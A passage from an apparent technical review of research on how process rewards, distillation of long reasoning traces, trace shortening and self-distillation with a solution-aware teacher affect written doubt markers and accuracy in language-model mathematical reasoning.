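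*Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes grading each step by how much it changes the chance of success, which treats the two differently. In the divisibility example, half of the solutions reach the premature 70 and all the others succeed, so the chance is 0.62 beforehand. It falls to 0.24 after 70 and rises to 0.8 after "Wait". The mistake scores −0.38 and the doubt +0.56, while a "Wait" that doesn't change the chance scores zero. This grade doesn't encourage deliberate mistakes, because avoiding the 70 scores +0.38, more than the +0.18 for the mistake and the doubt together. The paper measures progress with continuations from a different model, and reports better exploration and searches more than 8% more accurate than with outcome reward models.

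Step grading therefore tends to remove expressed uncertainty when it rewards traces in which every step is correct, and to preserve it when it rewards progress or recovery. This conclusion is based on how the grades work and on accuracy results, because none of these studies measured the calibration of a model trained on step grades. Uesato and colleagues came closest when they cut the error rate from 14.1% to 2.7% by withholding the 30% of answers with the lowest reward model scores. But those scores reflected the reward model's confidence, and the model that wrote the answers might have been as overconfident as before.

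Written doubt has received little more attention. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) tracks a "self-reflection score" during training for variants of its own method, but such a score can't show whether the doubts were justified. On honesty, *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many kinds of step reward, some based on entropy, on three model sizes and two datasets. None helped, and even the plausible ones suited only one kind of task.

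## Copying long reasoning traces, whole or shortened

Most solutions in the experiments so far are only a few steps long. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens per problem, including many rejected attempts, and developers often train smaller models to copy these traces. The best-known collection, from *DeepSeek-R1*, has 804,745 examples. DeepSeek-AI used it to train R1 and, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes, to fine-tune Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

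The reasoning traces came from an intermediate version of R1. DeepSeek-AI had trained it on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, then with reinforcement learning that included a reward for staying in one language. That reward made the traces easier to read but slightly lowered performance. The company filtered the traces by checking their answers, using simple rules where possible and another model, DeepSeek-V3, where not. Mathematics and code examples make up 97% of the reasoning data and average 6,094 and 7,436 tokens, respectively.

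The other filters concern only readability, so they leave backtracking and doubt in the traces. In the published mathematics example, the model writes that a formula may be too simple, rechecks its steps and finds no error. In a programming example, it writes "Wait" three times to raise points such as upper and lower case, but never changes the code. A student can therefore learn to write doubt even from traces filtered by answer. Some of that doubt may be a matter of tone, since DeepSeek-AI asked for a conversational style of thinking and even the trace for a short poem contains a "Hmm".

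### What the student learns from a long trace

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested which parts of a long trace matter. They took 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and made several altered versions of the set. One version instead used the same number of traces with wrong answers. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

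| Training traces | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2 |
| Unaltered, right answers | 66.3 |
| Wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All listed reasoning keywords removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final solution | 49.5 |

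(The paper prints 56.7% for the original model, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

The keywords included "wait", "but" and "let me think again". Removing all of them lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, while removing only a fifth lowered it by 4.0, so most of the drop may be noise. The experiment comes close to removing written doubt while keeping the backtracking, and it suggests that accuracy depends much more on the search than on the words that mark it. But the list doesn't cover every way of expressing doubt, and a trace in which the model switches approaches still shows that something was wrong.

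Deleting the whole search did far more damage. Training on only the tidy solution that QwQ wrote after its reasoning left the student worse than before training. A student trained on ready-made short solutions from a public dataset did worse still, averaging 43.8%. On AIME 2024, it wrote 687 tokens per problem, compared with 15,902 for the student trained on long traces. Length alone can't explain the benefit of long traces, because replacing their steps with steps from other traces largely preserved the length but still lowered the student's accuracy below its level before training.

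The damaged traces also show that a model can learn to write words of doubt without learning to check its work. When Li and colleagues deleted two thirds of the steps, the student used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but scored only 53.5%. A student trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. Frequent doubt markers are therefore weak evidence that a model is checking its work.

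The result with all digits replaced shows that Li and colleagues' conclusion, that structure matters and content hardly does, is too strong. The student also solved 85% of the MATH-500 problems before this training, so it had little need to learn arithmetic from the traces. With most digits replaced, "50 + 20 − 10 = 60" might become "57 + 30 − 18 = 62". A model that can already add may learn the form of the argument and ignore the wrong sum, but a weaker student might not.

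Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tried to copy the style of long traces without having a reasoning model write them. They examined 17,000 successful traces and identified four kinds of phrase that mark a turn in the reasoning: a realisation ("Wait"), a check, a new approach ("What if") and a synthesis. About 96% of the traces contained at least three kinds. They then prompted GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, to solve problems using such phrases, backtrack as much as possible and state any uncertainty explicitly. For comparison, R1 wrote traces in its own style. The researchers kept only correct solutions and used 18,242 traces of each kind to train three models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

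The imitation traces worked as well as R1's in some cases and nearly as well in others. Training on either kind more than tripled Ministral 8B's score on AIME 2024. Students trained on imitation traces that the researchers had altered to reach wrong answers still outperformed the original models. But the main comparison does not include plain GPT-4o solutions to the same problems, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the turning phrases. Both kinds of trace also made the students write much more.

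GPT-4o included expressions of doubt in these traces because it was prompted to. If a student model can learn almost as well from them as from R1's traces, the student's use of "Wait" may be partly a stylistic habit, and users should be cautious about treating it as a sign that the model has detected a problem.

### When 800 traces are enough

Models should learn habits of style quickly, and some do. In their paper on information allocation, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a range of models on LIMO-v2, a public set of 800 long traces from three reasoning models. The word "Wait" appears an average of 77 times per trace. Fine-tuning raised single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, by a factor of up to 2.6, but made other models of similar size and initial accuracy substantially worse.

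These scores are rough, since a 2.6-fold gain could be a rise from 5 solved problems to 13. Kim and colleagues also reported each original model's score at the better of two sampling settings, but used one fixed setting for every trained model. This makes the gains from training more convincing but may exaggerate the harm. For one reasoning model, changing only the settings raised the score from 50% to 80%.

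They attribute the split to the probability that each model gave to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" in the traces. In the models that improved, these words were less probable than most tokens but still plausible continuations. In the models that got worse, they were so improbable that the models would hardly ever have written them. Suppose a good reasoner writes "Wait" with probability 0.3 at a certain kind of step. A student that starts at 0.05 needs a sixfold increase, while one that starts at 0.00001 needs a 30,000-fold increase. In the second case, 800 traces might teach the student to write the word often without teaching it where the word belongs.

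This account fits the earlier finding that Tsui's Llama model learned to correct itself from late training with LoRA, while Ye and colleagues' arithmetic models did not. LoRA also worked on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in Li and colleagues' experiments, where it changed fewer than 5% of the parameters and taught the model long reasoning about as well as full fine-tuning did.

The evidence for Kim and colleagues' explanation is a correlation across a few models. A low probability for "Wait" may just indicate that a model was trained on less mathematics or fewer reasoning traces. A better test would be to take a model that LIMO harmed, make words like "Wait" more probable by other means, and then train it on LIMO again.

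A student model's existing ability also limits how much it can gain. Li and colleagues trained eight models on 17,000 traces from R1, and seven improved noticeably, though by different amounts. Llama-3.1-8B gained little on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Before this training, it solved fewer than 10% of them even when one correct answer in eight attempts counted as a success, so it had little ability for the traces to bring out.

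The doubt that students learn from LIMO seems somewhat related to difficulty. After training on LIMO, Qwen3 models wrote more doubt markers on harder problems, and smaller models wrote more of them than larger ones. Longer answers to hard problems could explain part of this. The students also took their vocabulary from the training data. Among models distilled from R1, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote "perhaps" more than three times as often as the 14-billion-parameter one on AIME 2024. But the LIMO students showed no marked increase in "perhaps" on harder problems, probably because the word is rare in the LIMO traces.

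### Shortening the traces

*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) measured what a developer loses by shortening long traces. Two teacher models each supplied about 283,000 correct traces. Two other models rewrote them, following a prompt to shorten each trace but keep the essential steps, the key insights and the answer. The rewritten traces averaged between 9% and 21% of the original length.

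The table gives overall accuracy in percent for three students trained with LoRA on traces from the more verbose teacher, a large Qwen model. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the traces more lightly than Ministral-3-14B did.

| Student | Whole traces | Rewritten by Llama | Rewritten by Ministral | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.8 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
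| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 78.1 |

Whole traces gave the highest accuracy for every combination of teacher, student and training method. Using rewritten traces instead lowered accuracy by 2 to 9 points, but made training 2 to 7.6 times faster and the students' reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter. The loss did not rise or fall steadily with student size. The smallest student lost the least under LoRA with the Qwen teacher's traces, but with the other teacher's traces it lost about 6 points, compared with 4 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B.

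This trade-off would be worthwhile for many uses. But the tests consist largely of school arithmetic and multiple-choice exams, many of them medical, and Qwen3.5-9B answered 78% of the questions correctly after training on answers alone. Search probably matters less there than on Li and colleagues' competition problems, where deleting it removed the entire gain. Griot and colleagues also stopped every answer at 8,192 tokens. Students trained on whole traces hit that limit on up to 15% of questions, so the limit may have hidden some of the accuracy lost through compression. As with other kinds of rewriting, we can't tell from the results which of the removed parts the students needed.

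The researchers also tried cutting off each whole trace at the length of Ministral's rewrite of it. This was clearly worse than rewriting for the smallest student under LoRA and for Llama-3.1-8B, but did about as well as Ministral's rewriting for the larger students.

Cutting a trace off works better when the cut comes later. Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling the Essence*, trained students on only the first half of each example, with the problem, reasoning and final write-up all counted toward its length. Averaged over five datasets and three teacher-student pairs, the students kept about 91% of the accuracy that whole examples gave on the 2024 and 2025 AIME tests, with a range of 75% to 99%. Training time and memory fell by about half. Training on the second half instead gave much lower accuracy.

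The first half works so well because it contains most of the reasoning that leads to the answer. In a sample of the traces, the first derivation of the correct answer came near the middle of the example. The text before it contained early ideas, real progress and, on average, between two and five phrases such as "wait". The rest was mostly checks, small algebraic repairs and restatements. However, Chen and colleagues used only examples shorter than 4,000 tokens, and in a much longer search the answer may come well after the midpoint. Student size also mattered, as models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters gained little from the traces at any length.

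For accuracy alone, the final write-up and the text after the first correct derivation therefore seem the safest to cut, and removing words like "wait" does little harm as long as the search itself remains. Removing steps from the middle of a search is riskier because later steps refer back to them. The checks after a correct answer are harder to judge. They add little to AIME scores, but a student model could learn from them to confirm or reject an answer, and none of these shortening studies measured whether the students could still detect their own errors.

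The most useful writing style can also depend on the student's size. In a blog post, *When Better Reasoning Traces Hurt*, a larger model solved about 1,700 school problems in several styles. One style restated the problem and ended by checking that the solution had answered the question. Training on this style instead of plain solutions lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 49.7% to 47.3%, but raised a 3-billion-parameter student's from 85.3% to 87.7%. The differences are small and come from single runs, so they are only a hint that a small model may use its capacity to learn the format.

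### Recovering from misleading reasoning

A student model may solve as many problems as before but become worse at abandoning a wrong line of reasoning. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested this in 15 models. They took a problem that a model could solve, kept an opening portion of its reasoning (or none of it), and inserted the beginning of the same model's reasoning about a different problem. The model then continued from there, and to recover it had to notice that the inserted text was irrelevant and return to the original problem.

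On problems that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts, the models recovered from reasoning that made no sense 74.9% of the time on average. Recovery had little to do with accuracy on the standard tests. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% on those tests and recovered 98.4% of the time, while AM-Thinking-32B had the highest test average, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time. LIMO-32B, trained on 817 selected traces, had a respectable test average of 67.3% but the lowest recovery rate, 29.3%.

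The interruption did the most harm at the start, before the model had restated the question. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original reasoning, every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B recovered more than 83.5% of the time on average. An editor shortening a trace might well cut this restatement first because it adds no information, but models seem to use it to recover.

The researchers also tested the opposite case by giving ten models the beginning of a stronger model's correct solution to problems they had solved at most once in eight attempts. On the problems common to all ten, no model succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. On each model's own set of hard problems, 18.6% of the partial solutions already contained the right answer, but the models still often rejected it and went in a wrong direction. Doubt can therefore lead a model to abandon a right answer, which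 weakens the argument that needless checks only add text.

To find out why some models recover poorly from a bad start, Li and Goyal trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on correct traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The students did about equally well on MATH-500, but after 300 training steps those taught by AM-Thinking-32B were significantly worse at recovering. They had inherited this weakness from their teacher, and filtering traces by answer can't prevent that, because a correct trace gives little indication of what the teacher would have done after a bad start.

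The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 600 or 800 selected traces, and on sets of 8,000 or more. Recovery was not always worse with the small sets, but it varied widely between checkpoints with similar test scores, while it was stable with the large sets. LIMO-32B's low score may therefore be partly due to an unlucky choice of checkpoint, which a developer looking only at accuracy would not notice.

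Reinforcement learning from checked answers repaired much of the damage. It improved recovery in the students of AM-Thinking-32B by 15.3% to 28.9% and their MATH-500 accuracy by 5.4% to 7.6%, and closed the gap in recovery with the students of the other two teachers. Li and Goyal suggest that this training exposes a model to its own messy attempts and rewards it for recovering from them. They did not test that explanation, but it fits Qin and colleagues' finding on Countdown that reinforcement learning improved a model's search beyond the traces it had copied.

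## Self-distillation from a teacher that has seen the answer

Shortening reasoning traces removes expressions of doubt along with much else. On-policy self-distillation can suppress them without anyone editing a trace, because the student learns from the token probabilities of a teacher that is a copy of itself with the solution in its prompt.

Two groups introduced the method in January 2026 with good results. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed the teacher a reference solution. On competition mathematics, their student matched GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the form of reinforcement learning from checked answers that DeepSeek-AI used for R1. The student's training attempts stopped at 1,024 tokens, compared with about 16,000 for GRPO. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced SDPO (self-distillation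 policy optimisation), a version in which the teacher sees one of the student's own correct attempts or feedback such as an error message. After five hours of training on chemistry questions, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model reached 80.0% with SDPO and at most 57.5% with GRPO. Across their tasks, SDPO's answers were up to 11 times shorter.

When Kim and colleagues applied SDPO to mathematics, the answers also became shorter, but accuracy fell, in one model by about 40%.

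### What the solution does to the teacher

Kim and colleagues counted doubt markers with and without the full solution, and under two other conditions. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose full solutions consist of a long reasoning trace and a final write-up of about 640 tokens.

| Shown to the model with the problem | Accuracy | Tokens | Doubt markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
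| Final write-up only | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A solution it wrote with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Surprisingly, the second row shows that a model given a write-up ending in the answer still wrote almost as much, and expressed almost as much doubt, as a model given no help. Doubt disappeared only when the prompt laid out the reasoning in detail. This supports the suggestion that STaR's answer-only hints have a weaker effect.

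SDPO passes the teacher's attitude on token by token. For an attempt y at problem x, with extra context c for the teacher, the loss is

L = Σₜ D( π(· | x, y₍<t₎), π(· | x, c, y₍<t₎) )

where D is a measure of divergence and training adjusts only the first distribution, the student's. Hübotter and colleagues show that this amounts to giving each candidate token a credit equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. In the earlier example, the student would continue a correct step with "Wait" with probability 0.3, and the teacher would do so with probability 0.01. The credit for "Wait" is then ln(0.01 / 0.3) = −3.40, and the credit for "So" is ln(0.99 / 0.7) = +0.35. These credits don't depend on how the attempt ends. GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same credit, so a "Wait" in a successful attempt usually becomes more probable.

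One might expect a teacher with the solution to remove needless doubt from the reasoning and add doubt where the student needs it. In the divisibility problem, for example, the teacher has better grounds than the student for writing "Wait" after the premature 70.

Even then, the student could not copy it, because the student does not have the information that tells the two situations apart. Suppose that ten steps look alike to the student, and that eight are right and two are wrong. An ideal teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.01 after each right step and 0.95 after each wrong one. The student has to settle on one probability for all ten, and which one depends on D:

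- With KL(teacher‖student), the order in Zhao and colleagues' formula, the loss is lowest at the plain average, 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.95 ≈ 0.20. This happens to be the rate at which the steps are wrong.
- With KL(student‖teacher), the order in Kim and colleagues' formula, it is lowest at the normalised geometric mean, about 0.04.
- The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far both distributions lie from their midpoint. With this measure the minimum is about 0.08.

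Hübotter et al. and Kim et al. both trained with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. So in this idealised case, even if all the teacher's expressions of doubt were justified, the student would express doubt less than half as often as it should.

Real teachers are also far from ideal. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as teachers. Seeing the solution helped them solve problems. On problems a model had failed in all 12 attempts, fresh attempts succeeded at most 3% of the time without the solution and 41% to 64% of the time with it. When the models continued from an attempt containing an error, the solution raised their success rate by 22 to 26 percentage points.

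But the teachers seldom recognised the errors. The researchers showed them unfinished attempts and asked whether each was correct so far. When the models could see the solution, they flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the attempts that contained an error, and the two larger models flagged fewer than they did without it. A teacher that continues correctly after an error is probably often following the solution rather than correcting the student. The test measured only explicit verdicts, and the teacher's token probabilities might contain a better signal. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) similarly distinguishes how much a solution helps a model that can see it from how much a student retains once the solution is removed.

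### Training on solutions written with the answer in view

Kim and colleagues first tried SFT on the teacher's solutions, which is simpler than training on the student's own attempts. They fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 800 correct traces that the model had written without help, and a second copy on 800 correct traces that the model had written with the full solution in view. The table gives accuracy in percent.

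| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Traces written without help | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Traces written with the solution in view | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Even on MATH-500, by far the largest of these tests, the score fell by almost 27 points. Further training alone doesn't explain the drop, since training on the unaided traces changed scores little. The traces that caused the drop would all have passed an answer filter.

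The traces averaged about 12,000 tokens in one set and 2,000 in the other, so we can't tell whether the result came from less doubt or less thinking. The published pair of traces is about placing eight rooks on a nine-by-nine chessboard. The trace written with the solution in view still opens with "Hmm, okay, let's break this down" and reads as if the model had found the answer by itself, but it never tries a second approach, while the unaided trace tries several. Some of the unaided trace's doubt is useless, though, since its last "Wait" leads only to the suggestion that "it's best to just accept" the total.

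In their paper on information allocation, Kim and colleagues targeted expressions of doubt more narrowly. They instructed five models to proceed "without expressing uncertainty or doubt", kept 800 correct traces from each, and fine-tuned each model on its own traces. No model saw a solution. The table shows how many of the 30 AIME 2024 problems each model solved in a single attempt.

| Model | Before | After |
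|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 24 | 13 |

All five models got worse, but the experiment is weaker evidence than this suggests. The largest model's original score depends heavily on the sampling settings, and it solved only 15 problems with the setting that the paper mainly used for single attempts. If the fine-tuned version also ran with that setting, which the paper doesn't specify, its real loss was two problems instead of eleven.

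The results for the base models are also hard to attribute to lost doubt, because these models showed little doubt before training. In 4,800 solutions, the researchers found only 22 in which Qwen3-8B-Base corrected itself and reached the right answer, yet it lost the largest share of its accuracy. Fine-tuning each model on its own traces without the instruction would have shown how much of the lost accuracy was due to the training itself. Only the self-distillation paper includes such a control, and only for one model.

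### Training on the student's own attempts

For the on-policy runs, Kim and colleagues used about 14,000 math problems, with attempts of up to 20,480 tokens. They compared SDPO with GRPO on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, whose problems were not in the training data. The teacher was a fixed copy of the original model.

GRPO improved the DeepSeek model slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0% on AIME and from 89.3% to 91.1% on AMC, and its traces contained somewhat more doubt than before. SDPO with the full solution reduced accuracy by about 40% on AIME and 15% on AMC, in relative terms. When the teacher saw only the final write-up, accuracy still fell, but by less. This fits the earlier comparison, in which seeing the write-up removed little of the teacher's doubt.

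Other models showed the same pattern to different degrees. In thinking mode, where Qwen3 models write a long trace before they answer, Qwen3-8B lost 12% of its accuracy on AIME and Qwen3-1.7B lost 46%. Kim and colleagues suggest that small models depend more on written doubt, but the DeepSeek model is almost as large as Qwen3-8B and lost nearly as much as Qwen3-1.7B. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct also fell below its starting point.

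Some of the doubt Qwen3-8B expressed in thinking mode was unnecessary, since GRPO also made it write fewer doubt markers and its accuracy stayed about the same. SDPO cut them further, and accuracy fell.

With thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B's answers were short and showed little doubt before training, and SDPO did less harm. SDPO raised its AMC score from 67% to 73% with answers about half as long, but its AIME score fell from 25% to 23%. GRPO led to much longer answers, more doubt and far larger gains on both tests.

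The researchers also had GPT-5.4 count every expression of uncertainty in the traces, however it was worded. The average was 21.4 per answer before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO.

The model's token probabilities changed too. The DeepSeek model's average entropy per token fell from 0.378 to 0.248 under SDPO and rose to 0.401 under GRPO. Fewer doubt markers can explain only a little of the fall under SDPO. In the model's unaided traces, doubt markers had an average entropy of 1.34 but made up just 1.4% of the tokens, so removing all of them would lower the overall average by only about 0.01. SDPO evidently made the model more certain of other tokens as well. In Qwen3-8B with thinking off, entropy hardly changed, from 0.100 to 0.099, though the paper describes this as a reduction.

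One AIME problem shows how a more certain model can fail. It asks how many ways there are to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns, read the same way, add up to 99. The digits in each column must then sum to 9, and the digits in the top row must sum to 8, which leaves 45 possibilities. The SDPO-trained model derived both conditions but used only the first, and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. It then checked its conditions against the example in the problem. The example satisfied them, so this check could not reveal the mistake.

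The GRPO-trained model got 45. Kim and colleagues credit its repeated reflection, but in the published excerpt the model used both conditions the first time and found nothing to correct when it questioned its work. The example compares a careless solution with a careful one, so it is only weak evidence that doubt made the difference.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether changing the training settings would prevent the harm. SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's, which might have explained the damage by itself. Lowering it to GRPO's value slowed the decline, but the model ended up reasoning the same way as it did at the higher rate. They also asked the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible. With this prompt, the teacher's full solutions contained 31.4 doubt markers instead of 8.8, still far below the 182.5 in unaided traces, and the student trained with this teacher did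 only slightly better.

Hübotter and colleagues used a moving average of recent students as the teacher because this made training more stable. When Kim and colleagues updated the teacher this way at a rate of 5% per step, which replaces about half of the original teacher in 14 steps, answers shortened faster and accuracy fell further than with a fixed teacher. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which the student learns to write more confidently, the teacher is updated towards the student, and seeing the solution makes the teacher more confident still. A fixed teacher avoids this loop, but it still expresses less doubt because it sees the solution.

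### Penalising the words themselves

Using a teacher that has seen the answer changes many things at once, so a drop in accuracy does not show that the loss of doubt caused it. Kim and colleagues therefore ran GRPO on the DeepSeek model without a teacher and changed only the credit for ten doubt markers. They gave each marker the model wrote a credit of −0.5, or its usual credit if that was lower. GRPO would normally reinforce a "Wait" in a correct solution, but this change made it less likely.

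The model wrote shorter answers and became less accurate than under ordinary GRPO, though its accuracy fell less than under SDPO. The paper calls this causal evidence that suppressing doubt contributes to the decline.

This experiment is the best evidence of this kind from the self-distillation studies, because the researchers intervened on the words directly. But the penalty also shortened the answers, so the harm may have come from less reasoning rather than less doubt. A better control would have put the same penalty on equally common words that don't express doubt. The penalty also applied only to the listed words. In the paper on information allocation, models that could not use such words sometimes wrote "hold on" instead. If the penalised model did the same, the experiment understates the effect of losing doubt altogether.

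### Why the same method helps in chemistry

Hübotter and colleagues' results were real, and they also came with shorter answers and fewer doubt markers. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to task coverage, meaning how varied the training problems are and how closely the test problems resemble them.

The chemistry set contains 2,400 questions of only six types, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight. A random 90% were used for training and the rest for testing, so every type in the test had appeared many times in training. In the programming task, the model was trained and tested on the same 131 problems, with some of the test cases held back. After this much practice with a procedure, there is little reason for a model to reconsider which procedure to use. In the mathematics runs, the model was trained on thousands of varied problems and tested on problems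 from separate competitions.

To test the explanation within one subject, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO soon reached high scores on the training problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, further shortening began to hurt performance, and SDPO fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. GRPO's answers became longer as the number of problems grew.

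On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, both methods did better with more training problems. GRPO's gain over the original model kept growing. SDPO lowered scores the most and suppressed the most doubt when it had the fewest problems. Even with the full set of about 14,000, it left the model scoring below its starting point.

So a narrow training set makes the suppression of doubt harmless only on that set. SDPO looked best on the training problems in the same runs that did the most harm elsewhere. Hübotter and colleagues tested their chemistry models only on the six kinds of question used in training, so we can't tell whether those models were harmed in this way. The explanation also rests on results from one model, and a run on a single problem differs from a run on 512 in repetition as well as variety.

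For a developer who needs a model for one well-defined task, the trade-off may still be worthwhile. However, SDPO did not always do better than GRPO in the other subjects Hübotter and colleagues tested. After five hours of training in biology, GRPO scored 3 points higher with both models they trained.

### Five reasoning models and a larger teacher

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found losses in accuracy using a different training set, and they reported the statistical error better. They trained five reasoning models on 15,000 mathematics problems, with the full reference solution in the teacher's prompt. The table gives average accuracy in percent on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 (another school competition), with 16 attempts per problem. The figures after training are averages of three runs.

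| Model | Before | After | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 31.3 | −5.8 (−8.4 to −3.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.6 | −5.5 (−8.1 to −3.1) |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | −5.7 (−8.4 to −3.3) |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0 | 68.1 | −3.9 (−6.4 to −1.3) |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 61.2 | 59.8 | −1.4 (−3.1 to +0.2) |

All 15 training runs ended below their starting point. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the intervals treat the 90 problems, not the 1,440 attempts, as the sample. The loss is clear for the four Qwen models but uncertain for OLMo. None of the five models has more than 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the much larger models that companies deploy would lose as much.

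Kaur and colleagues' most informative comparison changed only whether the teacher was given the solution. They used Qwen3-8B as the teacher for Qwen3-1.7B, because a copy of the student without the solution would start out identical to the student and provide no training signal. The student's average rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the larger teacher lacked the solution, and fell to 35.0% when it had the solution. The gain over the original model is within the margin of error, but the 4.2-point difference between the two runs is not. Both runs used the same student and the same limit of 4,096 tokens on training attempts, so neither the on-policy method nor the short attempts can account for that difference.

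The damage also depended on how long the model could think during the test. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as the originals or better because they finished sooner, so a developer who tested only at that limit would have missed the damage. With 32,000 to 38,000 tokens, the originals did as well or better, while the trained models' answers stayed much shorter.

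A teacher that saw only the final answer did less harm at long limits and shortened the answers less than one that saw the full solution. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' results for the write-up.

The effect also depended on whether the student wrote its training attempts in thinking mode. When Qwen3-4B did, its average score in thinking mode fell from 59.1% to 53.2%. When it wrote them with thinking off, that average was almost unchanged, at 59.0%. The teacher can only discourage expressions of doubt that appear in the student's attempts, and there are far fewer of them with thinking off.

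A teacher that has seen the answer doesn't always harm a reasoning model. When Kaur and colleagues used the method to train models on Countdown, one reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, improved by 1.6 points on average, including on AIME 2025, which is unrelated to the training puzzles. Ordinary chat models, which express little doubt to begin with, also gained slightly.

### Forking positions

Kaur and colleagues then looked for the points in a trace where the solution changes the teacher's judgement. They call a position a fork if several continuations remain plausible, which in their main definition means that the most probable token has a probability below 0.25. If that probability is above 0.65, they call the position a lock. "Wait" and "maybe" often appear at forks, but so do ordinary mathematical choices, such as which case to try first.

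On traces from Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, the median share of forks fell from about 8.3% to 3.5% when the teacher saw a full solution, and the share of locks rose from about 69% to 77%. For a chat model of the same size, the solution made hardly any difference. The researchers used only the first 1,536 tokens of each trace in the runs with a full solution and up to 3,072 in the others, so part of the drop may come from the shorter cut if forks are more common later in a trace.

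Showing the teacher the solution also reversed the credit it gave for reconsidering. Kaur and colleagues took fixed passages from attempts by the student, Qwen3-1.7B, and had the teacher, Qwen3-8B, score them with and without the solution. In an attempt that ended in a wrong answer, the student had written "But wait". Without the solution, the teacher supported these words. With it, the teacher gave "But" a credit of −1.96 and "wait" a credit of −4.97, so it assigned "wait" a probability about 144 times lower than the student did. It gave positive credit to the words with which the student then dismissed the problem. In an attempt that ended correctly, a "but" that began a correction received a credit of −12.70.

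These three passages were chosen to illustrate the point, but Kim and colleagues' measurements support it on a larger scale. Averaged over many attempts, the difference between teacher and student was 1.9 to 6.8 times as large on doubt markers as on other frequent tokens. Some of that gap is expected, because doubt markers occur where the model is undecided, and extra information changes the probabilities more there.

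The students only partly learned to write like their teachers. Doubt and search markers made up 1.08% of what Qwen3-1.7B wrote before training, 1.07% after training with the ordinary larger teacher, and 0.85% after training with the version of that teacher that was shown the answer. With the latter, "wait" also fell from 3.85 to 2.54 per thousand tokens.

Across the five self-distilled models, the change per token was smaller. Checking words became 17% less frequent, hedging words 4% and backtracking words 2%. Answers became 21% shorter, from 19,395 to 15,391 tokens on average. Most of the drop in expressions of doubt therefore came from the shorter answers. The models still hedged almost as often per thousand tokens, so they had not simply learned to stop expressing doubt.

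With the ordinary teacher, Kaur and colleagues trained one student only on its doubt and search markers and another on an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. The students averaged 38.5% and 38.6%, respectively. If training on the markers were crucial, the first student should have done better.

The teacher that had seen the answer did not narrow the range of answers either. Its student gave more distinct answers per problem than the ordinary teacher's student (6.7 versus 6.0) and solved almost as many of the 90 problems at least once in 16 attempts (61 versus 62). The student could still find the right answers but did so less reliably, as one would expect of a model that more often accepts its first result. Kaur and colleagues say that their measurements do not establish the cause.

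### What the solution adds to the teaching

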